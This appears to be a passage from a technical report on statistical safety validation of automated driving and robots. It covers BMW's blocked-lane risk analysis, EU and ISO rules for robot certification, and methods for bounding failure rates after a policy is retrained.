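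The first step is to find out which conditions matter. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a team tests how a sensor's detection distance depends on the obstacle's sideways position, the obstacle's angle, the car's speed and rain. Varying one factor at a time takes 100 runs and identifies only position and speed. Testing all 16 combinations of high and low values, six times each, takes 96 runs and also identifies the angle. The first design missed the angle because it varied it only at low speed, where it has no effect. Werling and colleagues generated the data from a known formula, so they could check that the second result was right. They also keep a weak factor in the model if it affects several sensors, because it could make those sensors fail together.

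Next, the team measures each sensor's performance within the scenario, so detection rates for the blocked lane come from tests with a stationary obstacle.

The team then links the variables in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it directly. If the direct influences on variable $x_i$ are its "parents", the joint distribution of all the variables is

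$$f(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

In the earlier rain example, arrows would run from rain to detection distance and to road friction, and from friction to braking distance, so the model would no longer treat the two distances as independent. The formula also lets the team estimate each factor from a different source. Obstacle positions come from customers' cars, vehicle masses from accident databases, and detection distances from the test track.

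### Simulating the blocked lane

A computer draws random encounters from the network. For each one, it selects a car or truck as the obstacle, then its position and angle and the automated car's speed, and finally a detection distance for each sensor. The second-longest distance determines when braking starts, because two sensors have to agree. If the car is travelling at speed $v_0$, brakes at deceleration $a$ and starts braking at distance $d$ from the obstacle, it hits the obstacle at

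$$v = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2ad},$$

or stops in time if the expression under the root is negative. At 60 km/h and 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 20 metres to stop. If it starts braking at 15 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h. A simple pass-or-fail score would treat this as no better than a collision at full speed, whereas the simulation calculates the lower injury risk.

In 100,000 simulated encounters, the average probability of a severe or fatal injury was $5.6 \times 10^{-5}$. At one encounter every 50 hours, this is $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ injuries per hour, more than seven times the limit for all hazards together. If the sensors miss obstacles independently, cases in which two of them miss the obstacle completely can account for at most $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ of the $5.6 \times 10^{-5}$, so at least four fifths of the risk came from braking too late. Counting missed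 obstacles would not have revealed this.

Sensitivity analysis identifies the inputs that contribute most to the risk. A local analysis changes one input slightly and recalculates the result, while a global analysis compares outcomes across the full range of simulated encounters. Here the car's own speed mattered most, and more accurate brake control would hardly have reduced the risk. At higher speeds, the car needed more room to stop, and all three sensors detected the obstacle at a shorter distance. Speed was therefore a common cause that using different sensor technologies did not remove.

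Fleet data showed that vehicles usually blocked the lane because the next lane was congested, so the team limited how much faster the car may travel than traffic in the neighbouring lanes. They chose a limit that brought the total risk within the budget, but Werling and colleagues do not give the resulting risk. The team rejected two other remedies. The sensors reacted late mainly because their software filtered out brief false signals, but less filtering would have caused more unnecessary emergency braking. A lower speed limit for the whole system would have made it available much less often.

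### How much the calculation can support

Werling and colleagues report a margin of $\pm 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ on the simulated injury probability. This margin covers only the randomness of the simulation, so more runs would shrink it even if the network lacked an important arrow.

Even after accounting for the scenario, the model still treats complete misses by different sensors as independent. Werling and colleagues justify this because the sensors use different physical principles and the networks are trained on separate data sets, but they acknowledge that the dependence between rare failures is hard to estimate. As with the snow in the earlier example, 1,000 test runs would probably not include a rare condition that blinds two sensors at once.

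Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including redundancy, in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. The study, done at the Technical University of Darmstadt with funding from a car-parts supplier, assesses the general techniques, not BMW's framework. They conclude that redundancy can reduce testing by a calculable amount, but that unrecognised shared failures could undermine the result and that the channels' confidence levels are difficult to combine. None of the ten approaches could fully replace road testing. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, but their criticism of redundancy applies directly to the blocked-lane example.

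The basic risk calculation is less controversial. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) recommends that road authorities use a similar one, which multiplies each scenario's frequency by the probability and consequences of a crash and adds up the results across the ODD.

BMW also monitored the cars after release. Werling and colleagues describe a team that works around the clock to review every automatic safety stop in the fleet and can have the system switched off on stretches of road where incidents cluster. They say the system was operating within expected norms, but they publish no rates. Injury records alone could not have confirmed the risk limit quickly. If 10,000 cars had each used the system for 100 hours a year, it would have taken 20 years without a severe injury to support the example's limit of $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour,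 and 300 years without a death to support $10^{-8}$ per hour.

### The objection to the decomposition rule

The decomposition rule in ISO 26262 required BMW to keep all three channels at ASIL B. Werling and colleagues object that the vote already prevents an error in one channel from affecting the car. They want the standard revised to allow numerical analysis of how software faults and performance limits interact.

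Their own figures show why such an analysis is necessary. If a software fault disables the channel that missed no obstacles, the other two must both detect an obstacle. At least one of them misses it in about 0.5% of encounters, which is roughly 450 times the failure probability with all three working. To keep the fault's contribution to the failure probability below $5 \times 10^{-7}$, the fault may be present in at most one encounter in 10,000. Software built to a lower integrity level could meet that limit, but the developers would need evidence of how often software built to that level contains such a fault.

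Werling and colleagues also want the standard to link each ASIL to a failure rate and let makers choose the risk limit separately, as IEC 61508 does. This would remove the contradiction over the blocked lane in theory, but careful development methods would still not guarantee a particular failure rate.

### Why BMW withdrew the system

BMW dropped Personal Pilot L3 from the updated 7 Series in spring 2026. BMWBLOG quotes BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, as saying demand was too low for the system to be profitable. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) also mentions the cost of lidar and the narrow range of use, and reports that Mercedes-Benz had paused its own Level 3 system. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that in November 2026 BMW was still developing the technology but not selling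 it.

None of these reports gives safety as the reason. But the features that made the safety case manageable, such as low speeds, dry motorways and an extra type of sensor, also made the product expensive and seldom usable. The replacement costs €1,450 in the iX3 and works at up to 130 km/h, but the driver has to watch the road, which also makes the safety case much easier. Werling and colleagues suggest that one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours could be acceptable when a driver can correct it, and 3,000 failure-free hours of road tests would be enough to support that rate. In the blocked-lane example, by comparison, the limit is one collision in 100 million hours.

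### What carries over to general-purpose robots

The method would suit a warehouse robot with a fixed route and a short list of tasks. Its maker could treat a person stepping out from behind a shelf much as BMW treated the blocked lane. A household robot that accepts any instruction is much harder to assess, because "tidy the kitchen" could involve a knife, a hot pan or a sleeping child. Analysts could still start with the possible harms, such as cuts, burns and crushed fingers, and identify the causes later. But they could not calculate how often each hazard occurs without knowing what people will ask the robot to do.

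Robots that are meant to touch people need a different measure of failure. For the car, every collision is unwanted, and the distance at which braking starts largely determines the damage. A care robot has to touch the person it lifts, so the model would need the force, its duration and the part of the body affected. A Bayesian network can include these variables, but injury data would be harder to get than it was for BMW, which could use decades of accident research. Positive risk balance also requires an injury rate for people doing the same work. A warehouse may have the records to calculate one, but few households do.

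Werling and colleagues assume that the maker has both extensive data from a fleet in use and a smaller development fleet with the new sensors. If a blocked lane occurs once every 50 hours, collecting 100 examples takes about 5,000 hours of driving. Collecting 100 examples of a hazard that occurs once every 5,000 hours would take 500,000 hours, and a maker of household robots would have to spread those hours over many homes.

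Frequent retraining adds to the work because fine-tuning changes a network's weights and makes earlier validation obsolete, as Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*. BMW's testers could reduce this work by recording the sensor data from their track tests and replaying them to each new version of the software. This would work equally well for a robot's person detector. It would not be enough for a policy that controls an arm, because a retrained policy may move the arm differently, and the recording cannot show what its cameras would have seen next.

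## What do laws and standards require, and when must a robot be reassessed?

Whether a robot needs a new assessment after its maker retrains its policy depends on which rules cover it. As of December 2026, none of the rules in the table below limits how often a robot may injure someone. The laws mostly require processes such as risk assessment and record-keeping, while voluntary standards supply the integrity levels and a few physical limits. The *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026), from the standards organisation ASTM International and the government agency Enterprise Singapore, only recommends what future standards should contain.

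| Rule | Main demand | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Directive | Process: risk assessment and safe design | Law until 20 January 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Process: as above, with new rules on software and AI | Law from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Process: risk management, records, human oversight | Law from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
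| ISO 10218:2025 (industrial robots) | Levels for safety functions, numbers for speed and contact force | Voluntary |
| ISO 25785-1 (self-balancing robots) | Not yet settled | Draft |
| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | Process: an assurance case | Voluntary |
| China's 2026 standard system | Mostly design features and process | Framework for separate standards |
| Singapore–ASTM white paper | Recommendations | No legal force |

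### From EU law to a performance level

The EU's current machinery law is a directive from 2006, which a regulation will replace on 20 January 2027. Machines that reach the market before that date must comply with the directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Both laws require the manufacturer to assess the machine's risks and meet a list of health and safety requirements, but neither sets a failure rate.

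The levels come from ISO 10218:2025, the voluntary two-part safety standard for industrial robots. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) put both parts on an official list on 7 September 2026. Since then, authorities have had to presume that a robot that complies with a part of the standard meets the directive's requirements covered by that part. The list will be repealed along with the directive on 20 January 2027, so the standard will need a new listing to give the same presumption under the new regulation.

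The 2011 edition required PL d for safety-related control functions in general. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the new edition gives each function its own default level. An emergency stop needs PL c or SIL 1, and a protective stop needs PL d or SIL 2. A designer can depart from the default after a more thorough risk assessment. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard are a separate class and usually need only PL b. The packing arm's protective stop would start at PL d here, one level lower than the PL e it needed under the criteria described earlier.

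ISO 10218 also sets numerical limits on reduced speed (at most 250 millimetres per second) and on the force and pressure of contact where a robot may touch people. These limits restrict how badly a single contact can hurt someone, but not how often contacts occur.

The standard covers only workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults (ISO, 2025). It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application can be collaborative. A maker can therefore sell an arm that complies with part 1, but whoever installs it with a gripper, a table and a worker nearby must assess that combination under part 2.

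In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in certain sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Most robots count as machinery, so the duties will not apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational risks, expects this to spare manufacturers a second assessment, but says the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

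The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. The new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI that serves only purposes such as convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In functional-safety practice, a learned policy needs no integrity level if a separate protective stop fulfils the safety requirement, but under the EU definition the policy could still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

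### Walking robots, assurance cases and China's framework

A humanoid that loses power may fall, and ISO 10218 was not designed around that hazard. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for robots that need active control to stay upright, and the standard had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. It will cover only industrial sites, so it will not apply to humanoids in homes or shops. A second part will cover installing such robots. In 2025, the leader of an IEEE study group expected finished humanoid standards in 18 to 36 months, or between March 2027 and September 2028 (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*).

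Humanoids are already in production, and the Chinese maker Agibot announced its 10,000th in March 2026, according to Robotics and Automation News. A month earlier, China's industry ministry had published the country's first national standard system for humanoids and embodied AI. The system is a plan for a family of standards, in six parts that range from basic terms and components to safety and ethics. Its safety content includes emergency stops, force limits and a safe state for the robot to enter when something fails. The article gives freezing in place as one example of a safe state, but that could topple a robot in mid-step. Under Chinese law, a standard binds manufacturers only if the authorities designate it as mandatory. The article describes the safety requirements as mandatory but doesn't identify any standard with that designation.

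A separate Chinese standard from 2025 grades humanoids from L1 to L5 on perception, decision-making, movement and collaboration. The grades mainly measure capability, so, as the article points out, a slow 10-kilogram companion robot and an industrial humanoid that lifts 50 kilograms could both reach L5, although the second could do far more harm.

UL 4600, from the US safety organisation UL, applies the assurance-case approach to products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless cars. The maker must keep the case up to date and track safety performance indicators, measurements that show when an assumption in the argument has failed. If the argument assumes that a robot meets one blocked aisle a day, the number it meets each day is an indicator. UL 4600 sets no acceptable failure rate, so the maker must choose and defend one.

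### How a certificate lapses

A certificate can remain legally valid after the risk estimate behind it has stopped being accurate. A robot's residual risk depends on how it behaves in each scenario and how often each scenario occurs. A new policy changes the robot's behaviour, as does a new tool, since a longer gripper reaches further and a heavier one lengthens the stopping distance. Behaviour also changes unintentionally as brakes wear and lenses get dirty. Moving the robot to a new site changes how often each scenario occurs, and so do gradual changes at the same site, such as a warehouse hiring more temporary staff.

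ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore say that safety assurance typically ends at deployment and does not cover how a system behaves after an update. They also say that a policy with 95% accuracy in a laboratory often drops to 60% in the field, but cite no study for these figures. They mainly recommend issuing certificates for specific settings, such as a hospital ward, and validating systems again after each update.

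The legal test for when a changed robot must be reassessed differs from the statistical one. The Machinery Regulation requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires new protective devices or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. If a retrained policy drops three times as many boxes near people but the existing guards still suffice, the update might not count as a substantial modification, even though the old failure estimate would be too low by a factor of three.

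For AI that the AI Act covers directly, a maker that has lawfully sold even one unit before the Act's duties begin can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. It must then meet all the duties, including a conformity assessment. This is a practical way to avoid recalling old products, but it also gives the maker a reason to postpone a redesign that would make the robot safer.

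### Monitoring the operational design domain

An operator can often detect changed conditions long before they cause enough failures to measure. The warehouse robot described earlier had a residual risk of $10^{-5}$ per task when people stepped into its path in one task out of 1,000. If a canteen opens next door and people start doing so in one task out of 200, the risk rises to $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Over 10,000 tasks, the operator would easily notice the expected number of people stepping out rise from 10 to 50, but not the expected number of failures rise from 0.1 to 0.5.

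A monitor of the operational design domain (ODD) therefore has two jobs. It has to stop or restrict the robot when a condition crosses a stated limit, such as a wet floor, and it has to record how often the permitted conditions occur. With that record, the assessor can carry an old estimate over to a new site. If no scenario is more than $w$ times as common as before, and scenarios that never occurred before make up a share $\varepsilon$ of tasks, then for an unchanged robot

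$$R_{\text{new}} \le w R_{\text{old}} + \varepsilon.$$

Suppose the old bound is $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and every familiar scenario is at most twice as common at the new site. The bound becomes $6 \times 10^{-5}$. But if the robot also meets glass doors in one task out of 1,000, and the old site had none, the bound rises to about $10^{-3}$. Most of that comes from assuming the robot always fails at a glass door, so a few hundred tests with glass doors would lower the bound more than any amount of further driving at the old site. The calculation covers only conditions that the monitor measures.

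### Checking the record after every task

An operator who monitors a fleet looks at the results constantly, which invalidates the bounds used for a test of fixed length. Sequential methods allow for this. To test whether the failure probability is below a limit $p_0$, the operator starts with a score of 1 and picks a smaller value $q$ as a guess at the true probability. The score changes after every task:

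$$\text{success: multiply by } \frac{1-q}{1-p_0} \qquad\qquad \text{failure: multiply by } \frac{q}{p_0}$$

If the true failure probability is $p_0$ or higher on every task, the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore check the score after every task, stop as soon as it reaches 20, and claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability was below $p_0$ on at least one task.

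Testing with the score takes modestly more tasks than a test of fixed length. With $p_0 = 10^{-4}$ and $q = 10^{-5}$, the score reaches 20 after about 33,300 tasks without a failure, compared with 30,000 for the fixed-length test. One failure divides the score by ten and adds about 25,600 tasks, for a total of 58,900, compared with 47,400 for a fixed-length test that allows one failure.

The operator can use a similar score as an alarm by choosing a $q$ above the limit. With $p_0 = 10^{-4}$ and $q = 10^{-3}$, each failure multiplies the score by ten, and two failures within about the first 1,800 tasks set off the alarm. If the robot meets the limit, the chance of a false alarm over its whole life is at most 5%.

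Both scores become less reliable if the robot changes during the count. The first score can reach 20 in June because of good results from January, even if the robot has been getting worse since May. The alarm reacts more slowly after a long run of successes, because each one lowers its score slightly. After 10,000 tasks without a failure, it would take six failures in quick succession to set it off. The operator can restart the alarm at regular intervals, but this causes more false alarms. After a change of policy, both scores have to start again from 1.

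### A new policy after 100,000 clean tasks

Suppose a fleet of delivery robots has completed 100,000 tasks without a failure, and the maker then installs a retrained policy. The hardware, sites and tasks stay the same, and the limit is $10^{-4}$ failures per task. For the old policy, the 95% upper bound is $3/100{,}000 = 3 \times 10^{-5}$, which is within the limit. That bound still holds for the old policy, but it can't support any claim about the new one without a further assumption.

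The assessor can make the assumption explicit with an allowance for change, $k$, which is the most by which the update could have multiplied the failure probability. If the new policy's failure probability is $p$, the old one's was then at least $p/k$. The chance of $N$ clean tasks with the old policy and $m$ with the new one is at most about

$$e^{-p\,(N/k \,+\, m)}, \qquad \text{so the 95\% bound is} \qquad p \le \frac{3}{N/k + m}.$$

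Each old task counts as $1/k$ of a new one.

| Assumption about the new policy | Bound on the first day | Clean tasks needed for $10^{-4}$ | Clean tasks needed for $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| At most 10 times as likely to fail | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 20,000 | 90,000 |
| At most 3 times as likely to fail | $9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0 | 67,000 |
| No more likely to fail | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0 | 0 |

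Using the old policy's record to certify the new one depends on the evidence for $k$. A better benchmark score is not enough, because retraining can raise the average success rate and still make a rare failure more common. Estimating $k$ by measuring both policies' failure probabilities would take at least as many trials as testing the new policy from scratch. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the update did no harm, the old record, however long, can't justify more than 90% confidence in the new policy.

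A comparison of the two policies' decisions gives firmer support. Engineers can replay the sensor recordings from the 100,000 tasks to the new policy and note every task in which it would have issued a different command at any step. If it would have issued the same command at every step, the robot would have moved in the same way and its sensors would have recorded the same things, so the outcome would also have been the same. The new policy can then fail only where the old one would have failed or where the two differ:

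$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + d\,r$$

Here $d$ is the share of tasks in which the policies differ, and $r$ is the new policy's failure probability on those tasks.

Suppose the old and new policies differ in 200 of the 100,000 tasks. The assessor splits the 5% error allowance equally among the three estimates, which gives upper bounds of $4.1 \times 10^{-5}$ for $p_{\text{old}}$ and 0.23% for $d$. To keep the total below $10^{-4}$, $r$ must be below about 2.5%. Instead of running 30,000 ordinary tasks, the maker can support that bound by recreating a random selection of the 200 tasks and running the new policy on them about 160 times without a failure.

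The method suits a component with a few possible outputs, such as a person detector that signals stop or go, or a planner that chooses from a list of routes. It works poorly for a policy that sends continuous commands to motors, because retraining changes nearly every command slightly. Engineers could ignore differences below some tolerance, but they would then have to show that small differences don't add up to a different outcome.

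If the maker releases a new policy every month and the fleet completes 20,000 tasks a month, no version collects the 30,000 tasks it needs on its own. Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false pass. A policy exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, so if a maker submits 12 such policies in a year, there is a 46% chance that at least one will pass. Keeping that chance to 5% for the year takes about 55,000 clean tasks per release.

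Collecting the evidence in ordinary service also puts people at risk. A policy exactly at the limit would fail, on average, three times in 30,000 tasks. The maker should therefore begin with a few supervised robots and keep the old policy ready to reinstall.

### Dynamic certification

Dynamic certification makes this kind of gradual release part of the approval. The assessor keeps a list of permitted uses and contexts and revises it as evidence arrives, instead of passing or failing a system once. Its proponents compare it to how the US drug regulator first approves a medicine for limited use and later widens the approval.

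One account divides testing into three stages. In early-phase testing, designers work with models and laboratory trials, when changes are still easy to make. In transitional testing, they test the system in real or realistic settings under close control and look for conditions in which it fails. In confirmatory testing, the system works in its permitted contexts under supervision, which the operator relaxes as the system's record grows. A bad result at any stage can send the system back to an earlier one.

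Their example is a delivery drone that shares an area with a delivery robot on the ground. The drone may fly only while it has a wireless connection. If it loses the connection, it lands where it is, possibly on the robot. The designers model the streets as a grid and assume that the robot moves at random. At each step, the drone loses its connection with probability $p_1$, and once on the ground it reconnects with probability $p_2$. Software then finds the flight plan with the best chance of delivering the package without hitting the robot.

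At first the designers know neither probability, so they assume the two are equal, which gives the drone a success rate of at least about 93%. If trials later show that the probabilities differ, the designers run the model again with separate values and can turn the result into a condition of use, such as $p_1$ not exceeding 0.15. A suburb might meet this condition but a city centre might not, in which case the maker could fit a better radio, add signal towers or exclude the city centre from the permitted areas. In a city with flat roofs, the drone could wait on a roof until the way is clear, which makes it safe whatever the probabilities are. But the wait could be long, so the designers would have to add the battery to the model.

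The condition on $p_1$ is useful because an operator can measure lost connections every day, whereas collisions should be too rare to count. But a success rate of 93% is far too low for a safety claim, and it depends on the robot moving at random. A real robot might stop for long periods at the doorways where the drone delivers. Dynamic certification also doesn't establish how much of the old evidence still applies after each revision, so the assessor still needs an allowance for change such as $k$ or a comparison of decisions.

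Parts of the approach already exist. Driverless shuttles in Singapore keep a safety operator on board until they meet the national standard's requirements for cybersecurity and software updates, according to ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore. In the EU, the Omnibus lets member states allow real-world trials of AI in machinery before it goes on sale, if the maker and the authority agree on a test plan. Neither arrangement specifies how many failure-free hours or tasks would justify the next step.
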